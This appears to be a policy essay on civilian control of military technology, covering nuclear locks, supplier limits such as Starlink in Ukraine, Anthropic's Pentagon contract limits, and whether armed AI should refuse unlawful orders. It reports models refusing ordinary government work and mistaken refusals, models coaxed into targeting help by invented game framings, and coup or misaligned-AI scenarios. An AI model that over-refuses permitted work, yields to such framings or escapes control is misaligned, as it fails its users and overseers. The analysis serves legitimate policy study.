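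### Two officers, and a letter in a safe

The sleeping officers mattered because of the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to be present with a nuclear weapon or its controls, each able to see and stop a wrong action by the other. Two officers must each turn a key to launch a Minuteman missile.

The two-person rule works best when officers behave independently. If one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders, only one independent pair in a million would. But people who work together are not independent, and they tend to relax when they expect someone else to check. According to Anderson's chapter, an American bomber mistakenly carried six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Several people should have noticed the warheads, but each skipped the check or did it badly, and the weapons were missing for 36 hours. Blair says Minuteman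 crews had been sleeping on duty for years before anyone permitted it.

Britain relies on people much more than the United States does. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, and the weapons have no permissive action links. Rear Admiral John Gower, who once oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, attributes this to the country's "last resort" policy in *United Kingdom* (2019). Britain is small, and a surprise attack could kill the Prime Minister and destroy the means of sending an order. If the missiles needed a code from London, such an attack would also leave the submarines unable to launch them.

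Each new Prime Minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each submarine with instructions for that situation. A commander may open it only after a long series of steps to establish that Britain has suffered a devastating attack. In any other case, the order must come from the Prime Minister. Two people handle the order at every stage, and two officers on board, neither of them the commander, check that it is genuine.

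In 2007 the BBC reported that a British submarine's officers could in theory launch without a code from the Prime Minister's office. The Ministry of Defence defended its safeguards, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The BBC was right about the equipment, but British governments had deliberately accepted the risk. The US Navy ran a similar risk for decades, and according to Bellovin its submarine missiles had a coded control only by 1997. The Soviet Union rejected an American offer of the technology in 1971 because it preferred having the military, the secret police and a political officer watch one another.

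No country is known to have suffered an unauthorized nuclear launch, so we can't tell from the record whether it is safer to rely on locks or on officers. Circumstances explain much of the difference between British and American practice. Britain normally has one armed submarine on patrol and can vet its officers closely, whereas the United States had about 7,000 weapons with NATO forces in Europe, many of them on other countries' bases. British practice shows that civilians can control nuclear weapons without a built-in limit if officers will do what the Prime Minister wants when nobody can make them, which is the professionalism that Huntington counted on.

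### How a supplier's limit differs

The nuclear lock differs both from Anthropic's two contract limits and from a refusal trained into a model:

| | Permissive action link | Anthropic's two contract limits | A refusal trained into a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided on it? | The President, after pressure from Congress | The supplier; the Pentagon at first accepted it | The supplier |
| Who can lift it? | Anyone to whom the President releases the code | Both sides, by agreement | The supplier, by training a new version |
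| What is it aimed at? | Use without a valid order | Two kinds of use, whoever orders them | Requests the model treats as harmful, whoever makes them |
| Do commanders know how it behaves? | Yes, from tests and drills | They can read it, but its edges are vague | Partly; tests can miss rare refusals |
| Can they override it in an emergency? | Yes, once they have the code | Yes, by breaking the contract | No; they must reword the request or use another tool |

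The analogy fails mainly because the two limits restrict different things. A nuclear lock checks only whether use is authorized, so the right code opens it for a catastrophic order as well as a wise one. Anthropic's limits restrict what the AI may be used for, and would forbid a fully autonomous weapon even if the President had personally approved it. On this point the history of the locks supports the Pentagon's position, because Kennedy tightened civilian control by blocking unauthorized use without reducing what he himself could order.

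The locks protect the President's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, which CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* describes, so they are no precedent for using technology to restrain a president. They also do not prevent the President from delegating that authority. In the early 1960s, while the laboratories were developing the locks, top commanders held secret presidential instructions that let them use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence that U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) revealed. Preventing an official from turning AI against the voters would require a different kind of safeguard, and Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, expects leaders to resist any safeguard that checks their own orders.

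The locks do offer Anthropic a more modest precedent, because they show that the people who make a weapon may be the first to see that it needs a limit. A weapons scientist proposed the locks after seeing a danger on a runway, and the weapons laboratories developed them. A private subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T managed one of those laboratories, Sandia, for the government. The government listened to the weapon makers, but it decided whether to adopt the locks and who would hold the codes. AT&T never had a say in whether a weapon would be unlocked.

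### What an AI lock would need

An AI limit would work like a permissive action link if public officials ordered it, held the codes themselves and could lift it quickly. Engineers would have to try to defeat it before anyone relied on it, and commanders would have to train with it.

Congress or the Secretary could require a code before an armed drone fires at a target it chose itself. The code would come from a named level of command and be valid for one area and a limited time, such as two hours. The drone's firing circuit would check the code with ordinary software, because a language model might accept a convincing forgery or refuse a valid code. The model's supplier would never hold the codes. If intelligence warned of a night attack on a base, the Secretary could release codes to the base commander in advance, which would deal with Michael's example of a drone swarm attacking sleeping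 troops.

This lock would be weaker than Anthropic's limit, since officials could approve the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out. But it would ensure that a particular official had approved each use and could answer for it. The Pentagon could break the terms of Anthropic's contract without outsiders finding out.

Surveillance is harder to lock than a nuclear weapon. Bellovin concluded from the nuclear locks that computer security designers should "find the One True Mandatory Path" and block it. Every nuclear explosion depends on a few components inside the weapon, so a lock on them stops every unauthorized user. A lock in an AI model would not stop an analyst from profiling a city's residents, because the analyst could split up the work, switch models or work without one. The lock would have to be on the data, so that an agency's database released location records in bulk only to someone with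 a code.

Such a lock could also restrain the executive branch, which the nuclear locks never did, if the code were split between the agency and a court. Suppose the code is 482,913, the agency holds the number 150,204, and the court holds 332,709. The lock opens only when someone enters the sum. If the agency's number is random, neither number alone gives any clue to the code. Banks manage the keys of cash machines in much the same way. A supplier that imposed this arrangement on the Pentagon would face all the objections about unelected companies, but Congress could impose it by statute.

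Either lock would bring back the always/never problem. An enemy could jam the drones' radios to keep a code from reaching them, as Lemnitzer feared for nuclear weapons, and a court might take a day to answer an urgent request. Officials could reduce these delays by releasing codes early, but each early release would weaken the lock. Inspectors from outside the unit would also have to check how people handled the codes, because a base that found the procedure too slow might leave a code switched on.

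## Limits held by private suppliers and foreign governments in other conflicts

Unlike the United States, which holds the codes to its own nuclear weapons, Ukraine relies on companies and foreign governments that can restrict much of what it uses against Russia, including a satellite network, rocket launchers and intelligence. Some have imposed restrictions during operations.

### Starlink near Crimea

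Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Users connect through a portable terminal, and SpaceX decides from California where the service works. The company gave Ukraine the first terminals after Russia invaded in February 2022, and Poland, the United States and Germany sent more. Ukrainian soldiers came to rely on the terminals to fly drones and aim artillery.

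In September 2023 American news outlets, citing a forthcoming biography by Walter Isaacson, reported that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea a year earlier, while Ukrainian sea drones were on their way to attack the Russian fleet. Isaacson soon corrected the claim. According to Snopes (2023), coverage there was already off. The Ukrainians thought it was on, and when they found out it wasn't, they asked Musk to enable it. He refused because he feared a major war.

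Musk says SpaceX had never activated the area. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access* quotes a correction saying that Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 km of the coast. In both accounts, Ukraine planned an attack without knowing where its communications would stop. Declining to extend a service is less serious than cutting off one that soldiers are using, but clear notice of the boundary would have let the planners choose another way to steer the drones.

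Musk later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. Snopes asked the Treasury to confirm this but had no reply by publication. Musk also said that he would have obeyed a directive from President Biden to turn the service on, but that none came. He therefore accepted that the American president could overrule him, but not that Ukraine's government could. Senator Jack Reed thought an official should have made the decision. According to Fortune (2023), he said that "neither Elon Musk, nor any private citizen, can have the last word" on national security.

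### The blackout around Kherson

A July 2025 Reuters investigation, reprinted by Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), described something much closer to what the Pentagon fears. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

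Nobody had warned the troops about the blackout. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav "stalled entirely." Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic, but it could explain very little. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the blackout delayed the offensive but did not stop it.

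SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The sources were anonymous, and two of the three could not recall the exact date. Still, the report is fairly credible because the accounts from inside the company match those of people who lost their connection near the front.

The three sources thought Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with a nuclear weapon. Some senior American officials shared that fear, but they had intelligence that Musk lacked. President Biden could also have pressed Ukraine to slow down, and he would have answered to voters for that decision. Reuters could not establish whether Musk spoke to anyone in the government about the outage afterwards.

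### The Pentagon becomes the customer

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine, but it did not disclose the contract's cost, length or other terms (Defense News, 2023). A contract should have given the government more say than it had over a donated service. By December 2024 two contracts also covered 3,000 terminals with access to Starshield, an encrypted military service that is harder to jam (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield*, 2024).

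SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. She did not say what the steps were. Ukrainian commanders therefore knew that the company disapproved of using Starlink on attack drones, but not when or where a drone would lose its connection.

In early 2026 Ukraine itself asked for limits on Starlink, because Russian troops had acquired thousands of terminals and were fitting some to drones, which made the drones harder to jam. According to The Insider, the connection was first blocked for anything moving faster than 90 km/h. Ukraine's defence minister then announced a whitelist, under which SpaceX would disconnect every terminal not registered with Ukraine. Soldiers registered theirs through the army's battlefield software, and civilians used public service centres.

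SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals in early February. Communications between Russian units deteriorated, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia was already less able to attack Ukrainian supply lines. This time a supplier's control over its network strengthened the Ukrainian government's command of its forces, because the government had requested the limit, announced it and told its own users how to avoid losing service.

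### The Starshield limits of October 2026

The speed limits also affected Ukrainian drones with ordinary terminals, which lost their connection above a certain speed. Reports of that speed range from 70 to 160 km/h. Crews of faster drones therefore used Starshield accounts, which were exempt.

On the night of October 14, 2026, the exemption stopped working properly. Drones began to lose contact at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities fly at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor that loses its link at 75 km/h has almost no chance of catching one. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, wrote that Ukraine's forces had received no warning and that a number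 of missions had failed.

A speed limit applies equally to an interceptor defending a city and a drone on its way to bomb a depot. If someone meant the October limit to restrain Ukrainian attacks, it was a poor choice. A Ukrainian specialist told Militarnyi that Starlink doesn't work over Russia, so the limit could not affect the strikes on Russian oil refineries that Washington wanted stopped. He did not rule out a software fault.

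Service was back by October 24, according to *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026). In November, Zelensky said that similar limits were again disrupting interceptions (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). SpaceX denied changing anything.

More than a month after the October limits, the public still did not know who had ordered them. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, cited sources who blamed the administration. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the decision to Musk. Musk wrote that the military and ultimately the President set any limits on Starshield. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone at the White House had ordered a slowdown, and Trump said, "It wasn't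 me, and I don't think it was Elon." Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, cites a CNN report that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers that the decision came from the White House.

The two main accounts are compatible if an official made a request and Musk chose to carry it out. The White House also had a motive. The Financial Times reported that a week earlier the United States had threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine unless it ended its attacks on the refineries. It seems more likely than not that the administration was involved in some way, though SpaceX's executives had an obvious interest in saying that it was.

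The arrangement made it easy for each side to hold the other responsible. Musk described Starshield as a system that the US government owns and controls. But in his letter to Musk, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, distinguished government-owned systems still in development from the service in Ukraine, which the US government buys and SpaceX runs over its commercial satellites. SpaceX can alter that service whether or not its contract allows it to. The current contract reportedly runs to April 2027 and Germany pays for it, so Ukraine depends on two foreign governments and a company for the service.

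Members of Congress from Silicon Valley wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions by itself or the President had restricted an ally's communications, and they called both possibilities alarming (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)). The two problems are different, because restricting American aid is a choice that belongs to elected leaders, even if it is a cruel one. If Musk acted alone, he took that choice from them. Nobody admitted giving the order, so voters could not hold anyone responsible for it. The main reason to prefer a president's judgement to a supplier's is that voters can hold a president accountable.

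Congress has started to use its own powers. DeLauro and McCollum (2026), the senior Democrats on the House panels that fund the military, asked Hegseth who had authorized the limits and under what authority. Himes, who is due to chair the Intelligence Committee from January, warned that it could not pay for "government systems that the government will not fully control." Two Republicans backed a congressional investigation. Meanwhile, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in December that Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink and that its NATO allies want their own systems. Johansen and Kruck would expect states to seek such alternatives, since a state gains leverage over private experts by making them dispensable.

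### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military was about surveillance, which was also one of the two issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes.

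Microsoft's standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians before the dispute began. But the company said it had not known what the unit was storing, and it does not read its customers' content. A review it announced in May 2025 had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking its terms. After the press reports, Microsoft examined its own business records, found support for parts of the story, and on September 25 disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit. It kept most of its other work for the Israeli military.

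The withdrawal appears to have had little operational effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the withdrawal did not damage the military's capabilities. Enforcing the limit probably protected few Palestinians from surveillance, but it ended Microsoft's part in it and confirmed some of the journalists' findings.

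The supplier in this case could not see the forbidden use, but enforced its contract limit after journalists and their sources detected the use. Anthropic would have depended on a similar leak to learn of forbidden use on a classified American network.

Microsoft's case is also not an exact precedent for Anthropic's limit, which protected only Americans. Most people in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so instead of appealing to the protection of voters, Microsoft had to rely on the broader claim that nobody should put a whole civilian population under surveillance.

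Israel had already protected itself against this kind of withdrawal by other suppliers. Its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, forbids the companies to suspend service even if Israel breaks their usual terms, according to an October 2025 report by The Guardian and its partners. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause has a similar purpose, but the reported Nimbus terms go further because they also restrict the suppliers' right to leave.

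### Google and Project Maven

Google decided in 2018 to leave a military contract without interrupting the work. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to develop software that could identify people and vehicles in drone footage, because analysts could not watch the footage fast enough. When Google's part in the project became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and a few resigned. In June Google said it would finish the contract but not renew it when it expired in March 2019. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

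The Pentagon had no reason to expect this when it signed, because Google had accepted the work without objection. But the department had nine months to find replacements, and other companies took over. Maven grew into the Palantir intelligence system that later used Claude. The government criticized Google but did not exclude it from later work, and in 2022 gave it a share of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

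Google's refusal therefore did not harm the military, and for the same reason it did not stop the use of AI that its employees opposed. The refusal also did not last. Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and the agreement for classified use followed in 2026. An official who had relied on Google's principles to protect the public would have lost that protection when the company changed them, without any vote.

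### Limits that one state builds into another's weapons

Governments also restrict what they give their allies. In December 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the 20 HIMARS rocket launchers it had sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. American officials wanted to reduce the risk that Ukraine would strike deep inside Russia and widen the war. It is unclear how much Ukraine's commanders knew about the change.

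The modification had little immediate effect because Ukraine had none of the long-range missiles (ATACMS) and could still fire its shorter-range rockets. Ukraine first used ATACMS in October 2023, so the block was either reversible or did not cover every launcher. Later limits affected operations more. In March 2025, the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence for about a week, which deprived crews of some targeting data. That August, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Pentagon approval procedure had for months kept Ukraine from firing ATACMS into Russia.

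The Pentagon thus had the kind of approval role over Ukraine that Michael accused Anthropic of seeking over the Pentagon. It can reply that American officials answer to American voters, who paid for the weapons and would suffer in a wider war. That justifies the limit from the American side, but the limit still denied Ukraine's elected leaders a lawful option they wanted.

The F-35 fighter creates a similar dependence for governments that pay for their own aircraft. Most operators rely on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the jet recognize enemy radars. In March 2025, when allies were worried about Trump's reliability, the Pentagon's F-35 office said the jet has no kill switch. But if the United States stopped those supplies, the jets would still fly at first, then become harder to maintain and easier to shoot down.

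Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said that month that he regretted his part in buying the F-35. A Dutch defence official, Gijs Tuinman, was less concerned in February 2026 and suggested that owners could "jailbreak" the aircraft's software as people do with an iPhone, though this would not supply spare parts. Israel negotiated the right to install its own systems, which shows that a buyer with enough influence can reduce its dependence before it signs.

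The United States has used this power openly at least once. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defence system. No F-35 had yet reached a Turkish base, so Turkey lost money and years of planning but still had a working air force.

### The cases compared

| Case | Did the user know before relying on it? | When did it take effect? | Was there a substitute? | Did a public authority order it? | What did it block? |
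|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | No | Before the attack, but Ukraine found out during it | Not in time | No known order; Musk cited sanctions | An attack on warships |
| Starlink around Kherson, 2022 | No | During an offensive | Not in time | None known | All communication through the terminals |
| Starshield, October 2026 | No | During air defence | Few | Disputed | Fast drones, including interceptors |
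| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Yes, in the standard terms | Mid-contract, weeks after press reports | Yes | No | Storage of a population's phone calls |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | No, but it had nine months' notice | When the contract ended | Yes | No | Google's further work on drone footage |
| HIMARS, 2022 | Unclear | Before delivery, reportedly | No | Yes, the US government | Long-range missiles |
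| F-35 | Yes, broadly | Not used on jets in service, as far as is known | No, for most owners | It would be the US government | Potentially the whole aircraft, over time |
| Anthropic's two limits | Yes | From the start | Not on classified networks until later in 2026 | No | Mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons |

The Kherson blackout is the best evidence for the Pentagon's view. A private citizen reportedly changed the course of a battle for foreign policy reasons, without telling the soldiers or, as far as anyone knows, the government that supported them. The limit applied regardless of use, cutting off a medic's terminal as well as a gunner's. Nobody who supports civilian control should want suppliers to be able to do this.

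Google's and Microsoft's decisions support the case for letting suppliers withdraw, because both governments kept full authority over their operations and found other companies to do the work. But the decisions give little support to the larger claim that a supplier's refusal protects the public, since the surveillance and the drone analysis could continue with those other companies.

Anthropic's limits were narrower than Google's or SpaceX's. They were disclosed earlier than Google's and, unlike SpaceX's, could not interrupt a service. Their weak point in February 2026 was the lack of a substitute, and Ukraine's experience shows how much that can matter. It also shows that a limit cannot be judged by its purpose alone. Musk's wish to avoid nuclear war was at least as serious as Amodei's wish to prevent mass surveillance, but Anthropic stated its terms in advance, while Musk reportedly acted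 in secret during a battle.

### Leaving a contract and interfering in an operation

If a supplier leaves a contract, officials can look for another supplier, change their plans or decide that the task is not worth the trouble before the military needs what it provided. But a supplier that interferes in an operation puts soldiers at risk by taking away something they are using. It also influences how the state uses force, even if it intended only to stay out of the fighting.

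Whether a company that stops serving a military has simply left or has interfered depends mostly on how much notice it gives. Stopping immediately, before the military can switch to another supplier, is interference even if the contract allows the company to stop at any time. Microsoft's withdrawal came close to interference because it disabled services that Unit 8200 had used in preparing strikes. Press reports had in effect given the unit seven weeks' warning, and without them it would have had less.

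A supplier's threat to leave can also cause trouble if it is unclear whether the threat is formal notice. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the SpaceX spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then retracted the threat. NASA's lawyers had to consider whether his remark counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract, according to the investigation that Daily Asian Age reprinted. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, called for contractual assurances that Musk would not cut off the government.

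A clause forbidding SpaceX from altering a working service without the customer's consent would have addressed the Kherson blackout directly. An "any lawful use" clause would not have, because it does not cover switching off the terminals.

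## Whether armed machines should keep the soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders

SpaceX could interrupt Ukraine's operations from outside the chain of command. People inside a chain of command can also stop an operation by refusing an order, and in rare cases American rules require them to refuse. Civilian control has always relied on soldiers who obey almost every order but will occasionally refuse one. If armed machines replace those soldiers, someone has to decide whether the machines should ever refuse.

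### When a soldier must refuse

American military law mostly requires obedience. A soldier who willfully disobeys an officer's lawful command in wartime can face the death penalty. But the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), requires troops to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit law of war violations," such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people or to kill prisoners. They do not have to check orders for doubtful points of law, and they may presume that an order is lawful unless they know otherwise.

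The Nuremberg tribunal rejected the idea that a superior's order automatically excuses a war crime, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Has It Wrong* notes. American courts-martial accept the excuse only if the soldier did not know the order was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either.

*Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) shows how narrow the duty is. Military law never defines an unlawful order, and it does not punish a soldier merely for obeying one. Soldiers who refuse an order risk a military judge later deciding that it was lawful.

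Maurer's example is the American strikes on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. In November 2025, news organizations reported that Hegseth had ordered forces to "kill them all" in the first strike, which left two survivors. Hegseth called the reporting fabricated. An order to kill shipwrecked survivors would have been clearly illegal. Most experts thought the strikes themselves were illegal too, but a drone operator could hardly have worked that out, because their legality depended on treaties and the President's constitutional powers.

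### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On March 16, 1968, American soldiers attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai, acting on faulty intelligence that an enemy unit was there. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people. Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, saw the killing from above and landed several times to help the villagers. He told a lieutenant that the villagers appeared to be civilians, and the lieutenant told him to mind his own business.

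According to an account quoted in *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025), Thompson then went to get people out of a bunker and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers. His medal citation, published by Military Times, credits him with saving at least ten lives.

Thompson reported the massacre, but the officer in charge of the operation dismissed his report. An Army inquiry then concluded that artillery and gunships had probably killed 20 civilians, according to the ABA Journal article *Sept. 5, 1969*. Lieutenant William Calley, whom the Army eventually convicted, said he had been following orders. The court answered, as quoted in War on the Rocks, that such an order was "palpably illegal," no matter how ignorant the officer who received it.

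My Lai is poor evidence that soldiers reliably refuse unlawful orders. A few of the men on the ground refused to shoot, but many others fired. Thompson's actions are better evidence that one person with an independent view of events can limit a massacre.

### Torges's single point of failure

Torges argues that automation could remove people like Thompson from the chain of command. Each level of that chain turns a broad order into narrower ones, until "take and hold this island" becomes a course for one ship and a target for one gun. People at each level can also question, delay or, in extreme cases, refuse an order.

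The US Air Force is developing drones that accompany a crewed aircraft and do the work of human wingmen. Next, a lead drone might receive an order to suppress the air defences in an area and divide the work among a swarm. In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Risa Brooks described a similar change, in which a commander might one day tell a system to "protect the carrier," bypassing the officers who now organize the ship's defence. If software takes over one level of the chain of command after another, the only person left in it may be the one at the top.

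As a hypothetical example, suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officers, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If software that always obeys replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 64%. The 1% figure is too low, because real officers influence one another and a leader can dismiss those who refuse, though the leader would still have to find replacements.

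Torges thinks three kinds of actor could exploit such a force: a hacker, an insider staging a coup, or the AI itself if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Forethought, which published Torges's essay, develops the second of these in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Amodei, Forethought worries that a leader with armed machines would need far fewer people to cooperate. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict.

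Forethought assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and no military has replaced its troops with such systems. But Torges's argument doesn't depend on complete automation, because the danger grows as fewer people control a decisive share of the force.

He draws three kinds of safeguard from nuclear practice:

- **Integrity of command** ensures that weapons act only on genuine orders, much as coded locks do for nuclear weapons.
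- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one commander or hacker can reach, and avoids giving every system the same vulnerability.
- **Soundness of command** checks the order itself. Two parties might have to agree before the force acts, or systems lower down might refuse orders on narrow grounds such as legality.

Commanders have good reason to want the first two, because both protect their control from outsiders. The third restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it. Torges is probably right about presidents, and American nuclear practice supports his view, since the two-person rule binds launch crews but not the President who orders a launch. Generals may be more willing to check their subordinates because, as Probasco and Jang point out, no commander wants to be responsible for another My Lai.

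### What a machine would know about an order

Models can recognize many plainly unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, but the paper calls these refusals fragile. An invented context can also lead models to comply with other requests they would otherwise refuse. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that researchers at Vals AI found about half of commercial models would identify military targets immediately, and almost all would if told it was for a game.

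*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found no connection between how often a model refuses and how well it follows the law when it does answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for legal compliance, at 92%, while a small model that could run on a drone scored 31%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations. Proportionality is a matter of degree, so a narrow legality check should probably not cover it.

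The wording of an order also rarely shows that carrying it out would be a crime. Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* contrasts a pilot, who should drop the bomb as ordered, with a platoon leader, who should refuse to shoot a prisoner. The platoon leader can see that the prisoner is helpless, but a pilot usually knows much less about the people below.

Like the pilot, an armed machine would often depend on the person giving the order for many of the facts. Someone using drones to attack the legislature in a coup would tell them that terrorists had seized the building. He might have some legal cover, because the Insurrection Act lets the President use troops at home when he "considers" that unlawful obstruction has made ordinary law enforcement impracticable.

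A check is harder to defeat with false information if it relies on facts fixed in advance. Federal law makes it a crime to send troops to a polling place during an election unless they are repelling armed enemies. Engineers could give a drone a map of polling places and make it stay away from them on election day. The drone would need a clock and reliable positioning, but no legal judgement. This rule would prevent only one kind of election interference, though a few similar rules could cover other obvious abuses.

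### Mistaken refusals and identical copies

Clearly unlawful orders are rare, so most of the orders refused by even an accurate check would be lawful. Suppose a force receives 100,000 orders and ten are clearly unlawful. A check that catches nine of the ten but wrongly refuses one lawful order in 200 would produce nine correct refusals and about 500 mistaken ones. Operators would soon treat every refusal as a malfunction and look for a way to switch the check off. Some mistaken refusals would also kill people, for instance if a drone refused to fire on a truck bomb because it had misidentified the driver as a prisoner.

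If engineers reduced the rate of mistaken refusals to one in 100,000, the same force would have about one. Today's general-purpose models are a poor starting point because they sometimes refuse ordinary government work, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

An enemy would try to cause refusals. Fighters could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks or pretend to surrender. The laws of war forbid these tricks, which sometimes fool soldiers too, but a trick that works on one drone will work on every drone with the same software until engineers change it. A hacker who got into the legality check could also disarm the force without destroying anything, and *Warfare* (2026) notes that people routinely hack computer systems like those in autonomous weapons.

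Identical copies can also wrongly refuse an order together, just as they can all misidentify the same vehicle. If 1,000 drones each wrongly refused one order in 1,000 independently, about one would drop out of each attack. If they shared the same software and data, the whole force would instead refuse about one attack in 1,000. The reverse error is worse, because if one copy obeys an unlawful order, they all will, and none will intervene as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai.

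Using checks from several suppliers would reduce errors. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 1% of lawful ones, and the weapon stops only if at least two object. If their errors are independent, the combined check misses 2.8% of unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 0.03% of lawful ones. But models that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns that common AI architectures reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to notice deception.

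A machine can check an order without blocking it outright. Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" flying over a future My Lai. It could act as a coach, telling soldiers that the people below are unarmed, or as an enforcer whose decision they cannot override. It could also take a middle course and report an ignored warning to headquarters. For most orders, pausing until a second officer confirms seems better than refusing, because that officer can correct a mistake and will have to answer for the decision. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that autonomous systems may operate where communications fail, and a drone that can't reach a second officer still needs a rule for what to do.

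### The case for leaving judgement to people

Many critics prefer to leave the decision to a person. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. A court can punish an officer, but *Warfare* observes that a machine has no criminal intent and suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame.

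Holland Michel objects in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that a machine that stops someone from breaking the law does not help them comply with it, because they lose the chance to choose. Their restraint becomes "some third thing" between compliance and violation. That matters for training soldiers, who may learn to try anything and rely on the machine to stop them, but it would matter much less to a villager whom the refusal had saved.

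People can also show mercy that the law does not require. The Institute for Ethics in AI recalls the philosopher Michael Walzer's stories of soldiers who could lawfully have shot an enemy but chose not to. A machine that checked only legality would have fired. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. A legality check would not replace that kind of judgment, because no one had given Petrov an unlawful order.

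But people at war often judge badly. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, whereas fear, bias and exhaustion impair real soldiers. He expects that machines will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. People who supervise machines may not exercise much judgement either. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones, 60% to 80% of the time. *From Reliability to Fit* adds that attention can wane and skills decay when people only watch a screen.

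Keeping one accountable person in charge also doesn't answer Torges, since that person may be the one giving the unlawful order. To preserve the safeguard of human refusal, a military would need several officers between the leader and the weapons, each with enough time and information to object. This would slow the response, and speed is one of the main reasons militaries want automation. The delay seems worth accepting for operations at home, where few emergencies require a thousand drones within seconds, but less so for a ship under missile attack.

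### Who writes the refusal rule

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that a machine that refuses its user is disobeying that user, even though its developers programmed the refusal. But the machine is also obeying whoever wrote the rule. Its refusal enforces a decision by elected leaders if Congress wrote the rule, or the supplier's decision if a supplier wrote it on its own authority.

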